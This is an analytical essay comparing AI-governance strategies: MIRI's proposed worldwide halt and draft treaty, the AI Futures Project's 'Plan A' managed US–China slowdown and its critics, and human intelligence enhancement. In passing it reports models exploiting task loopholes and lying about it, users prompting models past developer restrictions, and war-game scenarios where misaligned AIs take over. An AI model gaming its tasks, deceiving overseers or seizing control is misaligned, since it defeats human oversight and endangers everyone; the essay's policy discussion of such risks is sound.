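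Bourgon replies that the exact number hardly matters, since nobody would board an aircraft with a 25% chance of crashing. Scher and colleagues say the same of a 10% chance, and point out that the nuclear industry takes strict precautions against accidents hundreds of times less likely that would kill millions of times fewer people. This is a strong argument for governments to want a halt, but a weaker one for campaigners to make it their priority. If the risk is only 10%, a halt can reduce it by at most 10 percentage points, and a campaigner with only one career to devote to a cause needs the risk to be higher than that.

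Barnett rejects even the official's version. He thinks advanced AI would save and improve so many existing lives that the benefits outweigh a risk below 20%. Another commenter doubted that most people would accept a 20% chance of dying within five years for an 80% chance of a much longer life. Barnett also expects a pause to delay AI without making it much safer. If he is right about that, *h* and *n* are nearly equal, and campaigning for a pause achieves almost nothing, whatever its odds of success.

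### Why MIRI rates the alternatives lower

In January 2024 MIRI called it "very unlikely" that alignment research would advance quickly enough to prevent extinction. Scher and colleagues point to easier problems that remain unsolved. Users can still prompt leading models to produce what their developers forbid, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie about it despite their developers' best efforts. Harder problems will probably appear only in systems so powerful that people could not recover from a failure.

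The companies' main hope is to have AI do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues object that early systems may not be able to solve the problem quickly, and that more capable ones, which might, are more dangerous to create. They also argue that the early systems would have to be either aligned already or so well controlled that people could get honest work out of them anyway. They concede that the plan might work if companies acted with far more caution than they do now, and argue only that nobody should be very confident in it. That is enough to call the plan an irresponsible gamble for humanity, but not to show that it is less likely to succeed than a treaty that Duleba called an incredible longshot. MIRI bases that claim on its view that alignment is extremely hard.

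MIRI's *Summary: AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, from April 2026, also rejects three political alternatives to a halt. An American government project to reach superintelligence first would invite war or sabotage, and the winner would still not know how to control what it had built. Light regulation would leave the race as it is. Rival powers might hold one another back by threatening to sabotage each other's projects, but they would have to spot a dangerous project in time, and the threats could themselves start a war.

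A halt does not solve alignment either. One reader asked Duleba what doubling the available time would change. She answered, in part, that cognitive enhancement might produce people who could solve the problem faster.

### How a long shot could come in

MIRI has some hope for politics because opinion can move quickly, as it did in 2023. Bourgon says officials' reactions have surprised him since then. When he tells them that the companies plan to race one another to build AI that can automate AI research, and then use it to solve the safety problems, many say it sounds crazy.

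Bourgon's favourite precedent is nuclear weapons. He told Clearer Thinking that plenty of intelligent people in the 1950s thought a nuclear war was only a matter of time. Ronald Reagan later watched *The Day After*, a television film about the aftermath of a nuclear attack on the United States, and was depressed for two weeks. Bourgon believes the film did much to persuade Reagan to negotiate with Mikhail Gorbachev. He thinks Donald Trump, who likes deals and changes position easily, could change his mind in the same way if he came to believe in the danger of AI.

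The story shows that a leader's mind can change, but it is weaker evidence that an agreement can come quickly. The film aired in 1983, Gorbachev took power in 1985, and the two countries did not sign their treaty on intermediate-range missiles until 1987. Bourgon himself doubts that there are 10 or 20 years to build up slowly to an agreement on AI. He also admits an important difference from nuclear weapons, which the world learned about from the destruction of two cities. Nobody has seen a superintelligence, and AI makes a great deal of money.

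He still objects to people who agree with him about the danger but regard the outcome as settled. He argues that an agreement becomes less likely as more people call it impossible. He is right, because a treaty needs supporters, but confidence cannot raise the odds much if the other obstacles are real.

### What the draft agreement asks of governments

MIRI's technical governance team published its draft agreement in November 2025 so that something would be ready if leaders changed their minds. The United States and China would govern the coalition through an Executive Council that acts only when both agree. Scher and colleagues think the United States could gain about six months by pausing alone, before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If the two countries paused together but did not enforce the rules on everyone else, they might gain a couple of years.

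Members would have 120 days to find every cluster above the limit of 16 H100s and put it under monitoring. That limit matters because it determines how long someone cheating with a permitted private cluster would need to reach each training threshold.

| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 operations | No approval needed | Up to about 7 days |
| 10^22 to 10^24 | US and Chinese inspectors must both approve it, and only listed techniques are allowed | 7 days to 2 years |
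| Above 10^24 | Prohibited, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | Over 2 years |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 | Prohibited | Over about 73 days |

The last row is a weak point because 73 days, unlike two years, is not a long time to run an illegal project. By mid-2025, developers had also already trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Anyone can download many of these, and no treaty could recall them.

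The limits on research respond to a problem that a reader raised with Duleba in 2024. Algorithms improve about as fast as computing power grows, so freezing large training runs alone would give less than twice as much time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, in just over two years a run at the 10^24 limit could produce a model as capable as one from a run ten times as large today. Governments would ban research into better training methods for general-purpose AI and more efficient AI chips, and would also ban funding, teaching or publishing such research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, could continue. Scher and colleagues call research bans "normally a bad idea" but accept this one because they see no other way to make the halt last.

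They estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to follow many of them. Officials could interview them, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would be protected from retaliation and offered asylum. If a suspicious site were found, the Executive Council could order an inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in. However, every council member must agree to the order, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own sites. Each would then have to rely on its own spies, who could use everything the coalition's technical staff had collected.

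Members would normally begin enforcement with sanctions and other diplomatic pressure. If those failed, they could sabotage a project by cyberattack, seize its chips or, as a last resort, destroy them by military force. The attacker would have to state publicly what it was targeting and when it would stop, and it could not annex territory or try to change the government. Other members would promise not to retaliate, but a nuclear-armed target outside the agreement would have made no such promise.

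The agreement would have no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment, and it would still face enforcement if it then tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues leave the conditions for lifting the halt open. They suggest a field of alignment research with years of proven success, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a single internationally monitored project to continue development. The first two conditions would be hard to meet if, as Scher and colleagues believe, the hardest problems appear only in very advanced systems. Researchers barred from building such systems would have to establish their record on weaker ones, and sceptics could always say that this proves little about the more advanced ones.

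The halt also could not last forever. Bourgon calls such an agreement a stopgap for 10 or 20 years, because somebody will eventually find a way to train dangerous AI on a few ordinary computers.

Delay has already weakened one part of the design. The draft lets people keep using existing models because, as of August 2025, those models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence. METR's estimate of how much AI now speeds up Anthropic's progress makes that position hard to maintain. Scher and colleagues foresaw this problem, writing that once AI can do much of the research itself, governments have to control how people use models as well as how they train them, which requires more intrusive monitoring. A halt agreed in 2027 would probably have to be stricter than their draft.

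### The off switch

The off switch is MIRI's smaller request, for governments that will not agree to stop now. To stop quickly later, they would need to know where AI chips are, be able to check what people use them for, and decide in advance who can order a halt. Some of this takes years. Scher and colleagues use an estimate of two to five years to develop chips with built-in monitoring that could resist tampering by a capable state.

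People who think a halt is unnecessary can still support all this. MIRI's 2026 summary argues that it should be uncontroversial for humanity to be able to stop a potentially catastrophic technology, and that the same monitoring would help against terrorism and other misuse. Bourgon adds that the United States has selfish reasons to want it, because a government that fears AI-assisted hackers or bioweapons also needs to know who can train powerful systems.

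The long-odds argument is a stronger case for building an off switch than for seeking a treaty. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance that an accident makes governments want to stop AI within five years. Unprepared governments might manage to stop it in time in 20% of those cases, and prepared governments in 60%. Preparation would then raise the chance of a halt from 2% to 6% without changing anyone's mind about the danger. A campaigner would have to be very persuasive to raise it as much by argument alone.

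Yet a government with an off switch may find it easier to keep developing AI. Officials can tell themselves that they will stop when they see real danger, but MIRI does not think they can count on seeing it in time. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous, and there may be no accident to warn them first. The off switch is most useful to governments that would use it on incomplete evidence, and those governments need the least persuading from MIRI.

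### Plain speaking and its price

Bluntness is part of Duleba's strategy. Politicians usually trade concessions, and she feared that this would weaken any law against extinction until it was useless. She thought they would pass and enforce strong enough laws only if they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. MIRI's *Communications in Hard Mode* adds that staff should sound exactly as alarmed as the situation warrants and never say anything they do not believe.

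Several people told Duleba that this was a mistake. They said a group that wants influence has to build credibility, stay near the limits of accepted opinion and avoid risking its reputation on strange demands. Losing access could matter, because an official who stops inviting MIRI will not hear its views on smaller measures such as reporting rules or chip tracking. MIRI accepted that some people might discount or exclude it in the short term. It replied that many other groups already take the diplomatic approach, that their staff often agree with MIRI in private but soften the message in public, and that audiences can tell when somebody is managing them. It also thought that no diluted message could motivate a measure as drastic as a worldwide shutdown.

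This makes sense as a division of labour. If a dozen groups are asking for modest rules, one more adds little, and somebody should test whether officials will listen to the full argument. MIRI has also become less absolute in practice. The 2025 draft includes a path that starts with joint declarations and shared information and only later reaches binding limits. In 2026 Bourgon suggested that the United States and China begin by agreeing not to release downloadable models with dangerous hacking abilities, a promise each could easily check.

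But the division works only if the blunt group's mistakes don't discredit the others, and Dai warned that they might. If MIRI campaigns on a large scale and turns out to be wrong about something important, he argued, the public may stop listening to everyone who calls for a pause, including people who never shared its certainty. Being honest would not prevent this, because MIRI would have sincerely believed the claim it got wrong. Its staff could reduce the danger by telling officials what Bourgon told his interviewer, that his own estimate moves between 25% and 75%, and by basing the public case on the lower figure.

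## The case for a managed slowdown

Some people who share MIRI's fear don't want a full halt. The AI Futures Project calls Plan A, its proposed deal between the United States and China, "the least bad plan we currently know of". The plan's lead author, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, explained it in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a July 2026 podcast interview by 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He thinks that under present conditions advanced AIs would more likely than not turn on people, and he doesn't expect anybody to solve alignment in time. He and his co-authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening, and he thinks even a working deal would leave about a 15% chance of total catastrophe.

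### What the plan asks of governments

The main purpose of Plan A is to prevent an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and build better successors that do the research even faster. In the scenario, AI dominates the 2028 American election, and the new president has five options.

| Plan | What the United States does |
|---|---|
| A | Makes a verified deal with China to develop AI slowly |
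| B | Slows down at home and sabotages Chinese projects to keep its lead |
| C | Slows down by a few months at most, so that China cannot overtake it |
| D | Lets the companies race |
| S | Agrees with other countries to shut frontier development down |

The group also wrote short scenarios for the other plans. In those for Plans B, C and D, talks with China fail because the United States refuses to let China check that Americans are complying.

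The first of Plan A's four principles is to buy time. The two governments would forbid runaway automated research to keep AI improving at roughly its historical pace. In the scenario, development stops for about six months in 2029 while inspectors set up their equipment. It then resumes under the shared ceiling until the expert-level pause of the mid-2030s. By then the economy is doubling roughly every year, and only 8% of Americans have paid jobs. This is still rapid change, but the authors expect an unregulated race to be far faster.

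Kokotajlo particularly championed the second principle, total research transparency. Companies would publish how they train their models and post live logs from their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a company could misbehave for a month between auditors' visits, and that auditors might not recognise dangerous training presented as alignment research. A rival company reading the logs would have the expertise to notice and a motive to complain. Each country would still regulate its own companies, with no global regulator.

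Secret projects could read the published methods too. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, an essay by one of the plan's authors, estimates that they could use 38% of all progress under total transparency, compared with 7% under strict secrecy. In return, outsiders would see 90% of the information that matters for safety decisions, compared with none under strict secrecy. These are one person's guesses, but they show how much the planners would give up for better oversight.

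The third principle is wide diffusion. Other companies and countries can catch up if nobody can race ahead or keep methods secret. Without this, Kokotajlo fears that a few chief executives or one president could control the only army of expert AIs. For this reason, he thinks Plan A would be worth having even if AIs were easy to control.

The fourth principle is that governments should be able to reverse the build-up of computing power. Chips in new data centres would stop working unless the rival country kept sending them a code. The United States would also put its new data centres in Mongolia, and China would put its in Canada, where the other side's troops could easily reach them. If troops moved in, staff would destroy the chips before they arrived. The planners call this mutually assured compute destruction and hope it would return both countries to roughly where they stood before the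 deal, without missile strikes on Virginia. Kokotajlo doesn't insist on Canada or Mongolia and expects other countries to volunteer in return for money and influence.

He estimates that the first monitoring hardware would cost a few billion dollars, and that monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the price of each new data centre. Governments could start without the hardware by sending people to unplug the machines and check by touch that the chips are cold. That would be expensive mainly because customers could not use the machines.

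### Why the planners would keep going

The planners' main objection to Plan S is that international deals fall apart. Astral Codex Ten points to the START nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, which lasted a few decades before the two sides let them lapse, and to the nuclear agreement with Iran, which barely survived two years. Eli Lifland, another of the planners, estimates a 35–40% chance that a deal on AI collapses or stops working properly within five years. The group's estimate for ten years, according to *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, is about 50%.

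If a deal collapsed after three years, a shutdown would have provided three years of human thought, while Plan A would have provided that plus three years of research by increasingly capable AIs. Kokotajlo doubts that human researchers alone could solve alignment in a decade, but he finds it plausible that a billion honest AI researchers, each thinking a hundred times faster than a person, could do it in a few years.

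Working with stronger AIs might also make safety research more relevant. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* describes a hypothetical long pause before the invention of the transformer, the design behind today's language models. During it, safety researchers might have spent years on methods they later had to throw away.

Secret projects also make a long pause harder to keep safe. According to Astral Codex Ten, the planners calculate that a project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors might miss would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Under Plan A, the open projects could advance just fast enough to stay ahead of it, while in a shutdown it would have no competition. Better chips and algorithms would make the problem worse, which is why Bourgon calls even MIRI's kind of agreement a stopgap. Delay also leaves more time for a nuclear war or an engineered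 pandemic that AI might have helped to prevent.

This is a good argument against planning a fifty-year halt, but a weaker one for preferring Plan A to a shutdown of ten or fifteen years, since Plan A also needs a decade of cooperation, on more complicated terms. Two arms-control agreements are too few to show how long such deals tend to last, especially when one lasted more than ten times as long as the other. A secret project would also have less to copy during a shutdown. Kokotajlo accepts that a hidden project would probably steal much of its progress from the open ones, so the open projects could not stay ahead just by moving faster. He told 80,000 Hours that he might switch to something like Plan S if he became convinced that governments could make deals that last for decades.

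### Soares's objection

In a statement reproduced in the blogger thezvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, MIRI's president, Nate Soares, called the scenario the best concrete vision of a positive future he had seen but rejected its central step. He expects people working with AIs on alignment to converge on wrong answers. He thinks the right answer is probably to back away from building superintelligence with anything like modern methods, and that people will be unlikely to listen when they could push on.

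Kokotajlo shares much of this worry. He thinks the most likely way for Plan A to fail is that regulators approve a dangerous system they believe is safe. To prevent this, he proposes giving them more time and more outside criticism. That would help if someone understood the flaw, but much less if the whole field, including its AI assistants, made the same mistake, which is the case Soares has in mind.

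Still, Soares doesn't think Plan A looks "completely fatal". It might produce evidence that persuades world leaders to switch to Plan S, which he thinks "has a shot", though people would have to be especially competent and lucky to heed the warning in time. Plan A partly allows for this switch, since its pause in the mid-2030s can continue indefinitely if alignment remains unsolved. Countries would give up fairly little by staying paused, because they would keep the expert-level AIs and the wealth they produce. Shutting those AIs down would be harder, since by then they would be doing most of the work. A switch to Plan S is therefore much more believable if the danger begins above expert level than if the expert-level AIs are already dangerous.

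### Arnold and Larsen on a shutdown

Raymond Arnold, who works on the online forum LessWrong, argues that a shutdown is simpler than Plan A, a controlled advance, and only a little harder to achieve. Under either plan, the major powers have to find the chips, bring them under inspection and stop the race. He says a shutdown would then take perhaps two or three steps beyond Plan A, and it would be strange if those steps were the impossible ones. He complains that people compare a clumsy campaign for a shutdown with a skilful campaign for Plan A.

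He also rejects the complaint that MIRI's treaty has no way to end the pause. The treaty would create an international body that could change the rules once researchers had a convincing safety case, and he doubts that anyone can usefully say more in advance. Governments that prefer a slow advance to a sudden one can still choose it after the pause.

A shutdown does have a simpler rule. Officials have to enforce "don't train new models", while under Plan A they have to keep deciding which new models and methods are safe. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a training method that seems to make its model slightly smarter. The American agency has 200 staff and is also handling complaints about biased European models and an offshore data centre that harms fish. By the time it acts, rivals have copied the method and no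 catastrophe has followed, so everyone lets it pass. The commenter thought this kind of regulation could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two.

Thomas Larsen, who also co-wrote the plan, replied to Arnold that politics was not his main reason for preferring Plan A. He thought a shutdown would probably be slightly harder to achieve, though not obviously so, because people who dislike technology would find it more appealing than a plan that automates much of the economy. His main worry was that a shutdown would be unstable, since this sort of regime had often broken down in his group's war games. He added that if MIRI's international body began approving new AI, the world would be back in something like Plan A, but would have done less of the practical safety research that needs strong models.

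The group has run about 100 games, according to 80,000 Hours, but only about ten began with the United States and China already interested in something like Plan A. Those games went much better on average, though a few ended badly. In one, governments restricted computing power without looking at what companies used it for. Researchers made little progress on alignment for several years, a new American administration removed the limits, and misaligned AIs took over. Kokotajlo thinks something similar happened in one other game. In another, people solved alignment, but the American president became a dictator and divided the world with Xi Jinping.

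The ten games can help show how a real agreement might fail, but not how often, because there were so few of them, the players knew the designers' views, and a deal was half agreed at the start. The game with the crude limits supports Larsen, because the years of restraint produced so little. It also gives some support to Arnold, because the new administration still had the chips and could race at once.

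Larsen also said that a person would need to believe a very strong version of "current plans are doomed" to pass up Plan A. His colleagues' figures suggest that a more moderate version might be enough. If 35–40% of deals fail within five years and 50% within ten, a deal that survives the first five has about a 20% chance of failing in the next five. At that rate, around one deal in five would last thirty years. Suppose, for illustration, that Plan A needs ten years, that a shutdown needs thirty and then succeeds 90% of the time, and that nobody survives if a deal fails early. The shutdown gives an 18% chance of survival. Plan A gives 45% if the AI researchers have a 90% chance of solving alignment, but only 5% if they have a 10% chance. The plans are equal when that chance is 36%, so on these assumptions a person could prefer the shutdown without being nearly certain that the researchers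 would fail. A shutdown would be worth more if it needed fewer years, and much less if people understood alignment no better at the end. Larsen and Arnold both see human enhancement as one way to use the time.

### Dry tinder

Tom Davidson objects in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that a broken deal could leave the world worse off than no deal. Plan A holds back algorithms but lets computing power grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. By the planners' estimate, ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take about two weeks if the deal broke down in 2033, and less than a day in 2040. Companies would also have a public stock of algorithms that regulators had judged too dangerous to use, and a cheat could start using them at once.

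The planners rely on mutual destruction of data centres to prevent this. Davidson doubts that inspectors could detect cheating within hours or that soldiers could act before the cheat copied its best model elsewhere. Above all, he doubts that leaders would give the order. The fear of retaliation that deters nuclear attacks would here protect the cheat, because a country that destroys its rival's data centres can expect to lose its own. To stop the rival from rebuilding quickly, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then make up most of the physical economy. The chipmaker Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against American export controls, and the pressure not to wreck an economy would be far greater.

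Forethought therefore leans towards the opposite arrangement, at least at first. Governments would ban new chip factories and data centres and let AI improve slowly through better software. If that proved too dangerous, they could bring more chips into use later. Starting with more chips and then changing course would mean demolishing very valuable buildings.

Kokotajlo called this "a very reasonable alternative" and said he would be very happy with it. He still prefers to let computing power grow, because nobody can uninvent an algorithm and new designs are more likely than larger models to break existing safety methods. Plentiful chips also let companies use safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable English rather than in numbers that nobody can interpret. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* adds that inspectors can guard chips more easily than ideas,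 because ideas would leak to secret projects.

Kokotajlo answers that the order to destroy should be very costly, so that countries save it for real emergencies rather than trade disputes. If leaders held back because the danger seemed small, he says, the world would still be better off than it is today, with several more years of research done. That is reasonable if leaders judge the danger correctly and have time to think. A government facing a two-week intelligence explosion might do neither, and the planners' main fear is that officials will mistake a dangerous system for a safe one.

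This objection is more serious for people who are moderately worried than for the most extreme pessimists. Davidson points out that if an intelligence explosion without a deal is already 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one can hardly make things worse. But if the risk is 10%, partly because a shortage of chips would slow the explosion down, a large stockpile of chips could make things much worse. Davidson is still sympathetic to Plan A and thinks it would reduce the risk of an AI takeover overall.

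A shutdown can avoid the problem only if the stockpile of chips stops growing. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement proposed destroying many existing chips, along with the factories and machines that make them, so that the race would take 10 to 20 years to restart. The project replied that this might be at least as good as Plan A, with one drawback. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips, which would give little advantage in a world full of data centres, would give a large one in a world without them.

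### What an advocate has to decide now

Advocates can postpone much of this argument, because whether governments should pause at expert level in 2035, or how they should restart after a shutdown, makes little difference to what anyone should ask of Congress this year. Kokotajlo's list for 2026 and 2027 includes chip tracking, whistleblower protection, government staff who can test models, and equipment to monitor data centres. Plan S requires all of these too. He has also come to think that the United States should regulate its own companies before it approaches China, perhaps by making them keep 80% of their computing power for customers and use only 20% for research. China would take an offer more seriously from a country that had already restricted its own companies. Slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which learn so much from them.

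The dispute over stability also doesn't change much yet. Negotiators should make deals hard to leave whether Larsen is right that deals decay or Arnold is right that a shutdown is close to Plan A.

How much a slowdown helps depends on the quality of the first laws. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the safety organisation Redwood Research, thinks Plan A would still help if governments carried it out only partly or rather badly, according to thezvi. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* is more cautious. It estimates the chance of a great future at 95% after ten well-run years of Plan A, 50% after ten years of crude limits on computing power, and 20% with no slowdown. By these estimates a crude limit is well worth having, but the essay warns that a slowdown that comes too early or is badly governed could do net harm by using up political support while chips accumulate. On this view,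 campaigners should consider what a proposed pause would achieve before they welcome a long one.

Companies are already building data centres, so advocates have to decide now whether to oppose them. A supporter of Plan A can accept new ones if the law requires monitoring and a way to disable them. Someone persuaded by Davidson, or by the case for a shutdown, should try to stop construction. An undecided advocate has some reason to side with Davidson, because a government can more easily approve a data centre later than demolish one.

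The camps also disagree about publishing research. Plan A would have companies publish their training methods, while MIRI's draft treaty would forbid publishing much of the same material. An advocate who hasn't chosen between them can still press companies to disclose safety test results, accidents and the values they train into their models. It would be sensible to wait before demanding that companies publish their algorithms, because no later treaty could make them secret again.

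## The case for human intelligence enhancement

A halt would give people time, but somebody would still have to solve alignment. Under Plan A, AI systems would do most of that work. Yudkowsky, Soares and Wei Dai would rather leave it to smarter humans, because they doubt that anyone alive today could solve the problem or tell whether an AI had solved it.

### Why smarter people might succeed

In 2011 Dai thought that humans seemed barely smart enough, at best, to build any superintelligence, and that it would be a surprising coincidence if the same level of intelligence were enough to build a safe one. If a safe one takes more intelligence, people at today's level will build a dangerous one first. He suggested producing many more people as gifted as the mathematician John von Neumann, by cloning or embryo selection, and trying to delay AI until they had grown up.

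Dai's argument works only if exceptional intelligence can solve alignment. One critic has since argued that Newton's and Maxwell's discoveries probably required more intelligence than inventing a decent steam engine or rocket, but that the machines were harder for societies to produce because they took more working hours and probably more frustration and personal risk. If alignment is like rocketry, a larger and better-funded field of ordinary researchers might solve it.

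Yudkowsky and Soares are more concerned with judgement. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a page on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that alignment looks solvable in principle, but that people who think they have solved it will usually be wrong. They compare today's researchers with alchemists, who could not tell a feeling of enlightenment from the knowledge that would turn lead into gold. Humanity could survive the alchemists' mistakes, but a mistake about superintelligence could kill everyone. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves, and would expect an idea to work only when it would. *Upgrading the AI Safety Community*, an online post, quotes Yudkowsky's guess that unenhanced researchers would still fail after a century of trying, because they would settle on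 a "plausible-sounding non-solution" and everyone would die.

They chose Einstein because he worked out general relativity from slight evidence, long before satellite clocks could confirm it. But he also spent his last three decades on a unified theory that failed, so even he couldn't reliably tell when he was wrong. Nobody knows whether the ability to recognise one's own mistakes keeps improving with intelligence beyond the top of the human range. If overconfidence is the main problem, an organisation that insisted on outside checks might reduce it sooner than biological enhancement could.

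Enhanced humans would have one clear advantage over AI systems as researchers because they would have ordinary human brains and emotions, so other people could understand them and judge their characters in the usual ways. They would also only need to be smart enough to design a safe AI deliberately instead of growing one by training, and that wouldn't require superintelligence.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, who moved to this field from alignment research, makes a broader case in *HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), using HIA, or human intelligence amplification, as his term for enhancement. He argues that good outcomes require more precision than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do afterwards. People trying to build any powerful AI can also learn from each failure, while people who need a safe one may get only one attempt. Extra intelligence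 should therefore help the careful builders more. If alignment still proved too hard, smarter people might find better ways to enforce a ban or persuade others to support one.

He also argues that making people more intelligent would probably reduce the danger from AI, because making them less intelligent would not, and it would be odd if the present level happened to be the safest. The claim that lower intelligence would not reduce the danger is doubtful, especially for a pessimist. A less intelligent humanity might take another century to build superintelligence, and supporters of a halt want that delay.

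### Choosing among embryos

IVF often produces several embryos, and companies already test them so that parents can pick one with a lower risk of disease. The same genetic data can predict intelligence, though not very well. Researchers compare the DNA and intelligence test results of very large numbers of people to find genetic variants associated with slightly higher or lower results. An embryo's polygenic score is the sum of these tiny effects for all the variants it carries.

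Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* (2024) cites a genetic score that explains a little over 12% of the variation in IQ. By a rough calculation, using it to choose the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise a child's expected IQ by 5.7 points. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and embryos from the same parents have about half the genetic variance of unrelated people, so the part of their IQ that the score can predict has a standard deviation of 15 × √(0.12 ÷ 2), or 3.7 points. The highest-scoring of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, which gives the 5.7 points.

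| Embryos to choose from | Expected gain if the score explains 12% | Expected gain if it explains 24% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.1 points | 2.9 points |
| 5 | 4.3 points | 6.0 points |
| 10 | 5.7 points | 8.0 points |
| 100 | 9.2 points | 13.0 points |
| 1,000 | 11.9 points | 16.8 points |

The real gains would probably be smaller than these modelled ones. The model assumes that every embryo could become a healthy child. It also assumes that the score predicts differences between siblings as well as it does between strangers, although the score partly reflects the kind of family a person grew up in, which siblings share. Nobody can measure the effect on adult intelligence until the children are adults.

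Choosing from a hundred times as many embryos only about doubles the gain. If every family chose the best of ten, the number of people with an IQ above 145 would nearly triple, which might matter a good deal for science. But Yudkowsky's argument requires people more capable than the best researchers already alive, and this would produce very few of them.

### Building a genome in the laboratory

Larger gains would take many rounds of selection. In iterated embryo selection, a laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine them into new embryos and choose again, so that several generations passed before anyone was born. Iterated meiotic selection would do this without embryos, by repeatedly putting cells in a dish through meiosis, the division that shuffles genes when the body makes eggs and sperm, and keeping the best cells each time. The laboratory could also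 combine the best chromosomes from different cells, or edit variants directly with a tool such as CRISPR.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that iterated meiotic selection could raise a polygenic score by more than ten standard deviations in a few months for very roughly $100,000, once somebody gets meiosis to work in cells that can grow in culture. Choosing the best of ten embryos raises the score by about 1.1 standard deviations. If the score explains a ninth of the variation in IQ, raising it by ten standard deviations would raise IQ by about 3.3 standard deviations, or 50 points.

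That would take an otherwise average child to an IQ of 150, a level that about one person in 2,300 reaches naturally and that millions of living people already have. Benson-Tilsen's own target is seven standard deviations above average, or roughly one person in a trillion, so he would also need very gifted parents, a more accurate score or stronger selection. The calculation also assumes that the effects of variants keep adding up in combinations nobody has ever carried. One reason for doubt is that natural selection might already have spread any simple change that made people smarter without drawbacks. Benson-Tilsen replies that some old drawbacks no longer matter. For example, a brain that burns more energy was a serious handicap when food was scarce.

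The main obstacle is that scientists don't yet know how to reliably give laboratory-grown cells the right epigenetic marks, the chemical marks in eggs and sperm that control which genes an embryo uses. Mistakes could stop an embryo developing or harm the child. An entrepreneur in the field said in 2025 that one promising project had stalled because it lacked $4 million to test its method on primates. He thought the technology to produce healthy children of exceptional intelligence was five to eight years away. In the comments on *HIA and X-risk part 2* (2026), Benson-Tilsen guessed that it might take five to ten years with roughly $200 million to $1 billion. Both men are advocates, and their estimates don't include the years the children would need to grow up.

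A reader there expected a much slower path, because regulators would want to see one lightly modified generation reach adulthood in good health before allowing larger changes. On that schedule, even a gain of 20 to 30 points would be about 50 years away. The reader called this a wild guess, but medicine is usually this cautious about experiments on children.

### Enhancing adults

A method that worked on adults would avoid most of the wait for enhanced children to grow up, but none is close to ready. Editing genes in an adult's brain requires delivering the editor to a great many cells without damaging their DNA. Many of the relevant genes also have their effect before adulthood. Benson-Tilsen's optimistic upper limit is a gain of two or three standard deviations, or 30 to 45 IQ points.

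Nobody knows what the computer in a brain-computer interface should compute to help a person have better ideas. Benson-Tilsen prefers to connect distant parts of one brain, or two people's brains, and let the neurons learn to use the link. In 2024 implants offered fewer than 10,000 connections, and he thought a large effect within one brain would probably take more than a million. Reaching that number would require at least two tenfold increases, and he expects that each could take years. Current electrodes also kill more neurons than they record.

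Whole-brain emulation could bring the largest gains, because a mind in software could run fast and copy itself. Scientists would have to scan a brain in great detail and simulate how its neurons change over seconds and hours, a process they understand poorly. A reader of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* reported that bettors on the forecasting site Manifold gave emulation a 48% chance by 2039. Another reader called this weak evidence, because bettors have little reason to tie up their stakes for years. Benson-Tilsen thinks emulation will take longer than genetic methods. He also considers it very dangerous, because a partial success could teach companies how to build superintelligence and a slightly wrong copy might have distorted values. Soares has favoured emulation, so supporters of enhancement disagree about which kind would be safe.

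In an August 2026 *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen says he doubts that adult methods would be much faster. Billions of living people have already supplied evidence about which genes go with intelligence, while a new adult treatment would start with no data, and a year's trial on one volunteer would yield a single result. Animal tests can show whether the treatment is safe, but not whether it would make a person better at philosophy. He would join an adult programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and expects decades of work without one. Smaller, quicker improvements may not be an easy first step. In another *FAQ*, he argues that the hard part is finding good evidence that a method raises general intelligence at all, and that anyone with that evidence could probably develop the method into a strong one.

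### Whether there is time

Genetic enhancement would take twenty-five years: five to develop a method and twenty for the first children to grow up. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a halt, and that the chance of nobody building superintelligence in that time is 50% with a halt and 5% without one. Enhancement would then have time to matter in 0.1 × 50% + 0.9 × 5% = 9.5% of cases, just over half of which involve a halt. If a halt were impossible, the figure would be 5%.

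Each of the other rows below changes one assumption. Rows that change the number of years use a constant annual chance of superintelligence of 11.3% without a halt and 2.7% with one.

| Illustrative case | Years needed | Still unbuilt without a halt | Still unbuilt with a halt | Enhancement has time | Share of those cases with a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 25 | 5% | 50% | 9.5% | 53% |
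| Faster AI progress | 25 | 1% | 50% | 5.9% | 85% |
| Slower AI progress | 25 | 25% | 50% | 27.5% | 18% |
| Adult method | 10 | 30% | 76% | 35% | 22% |
| Slower biology | 35 | 1.5% | 38% | 5% | 74% |

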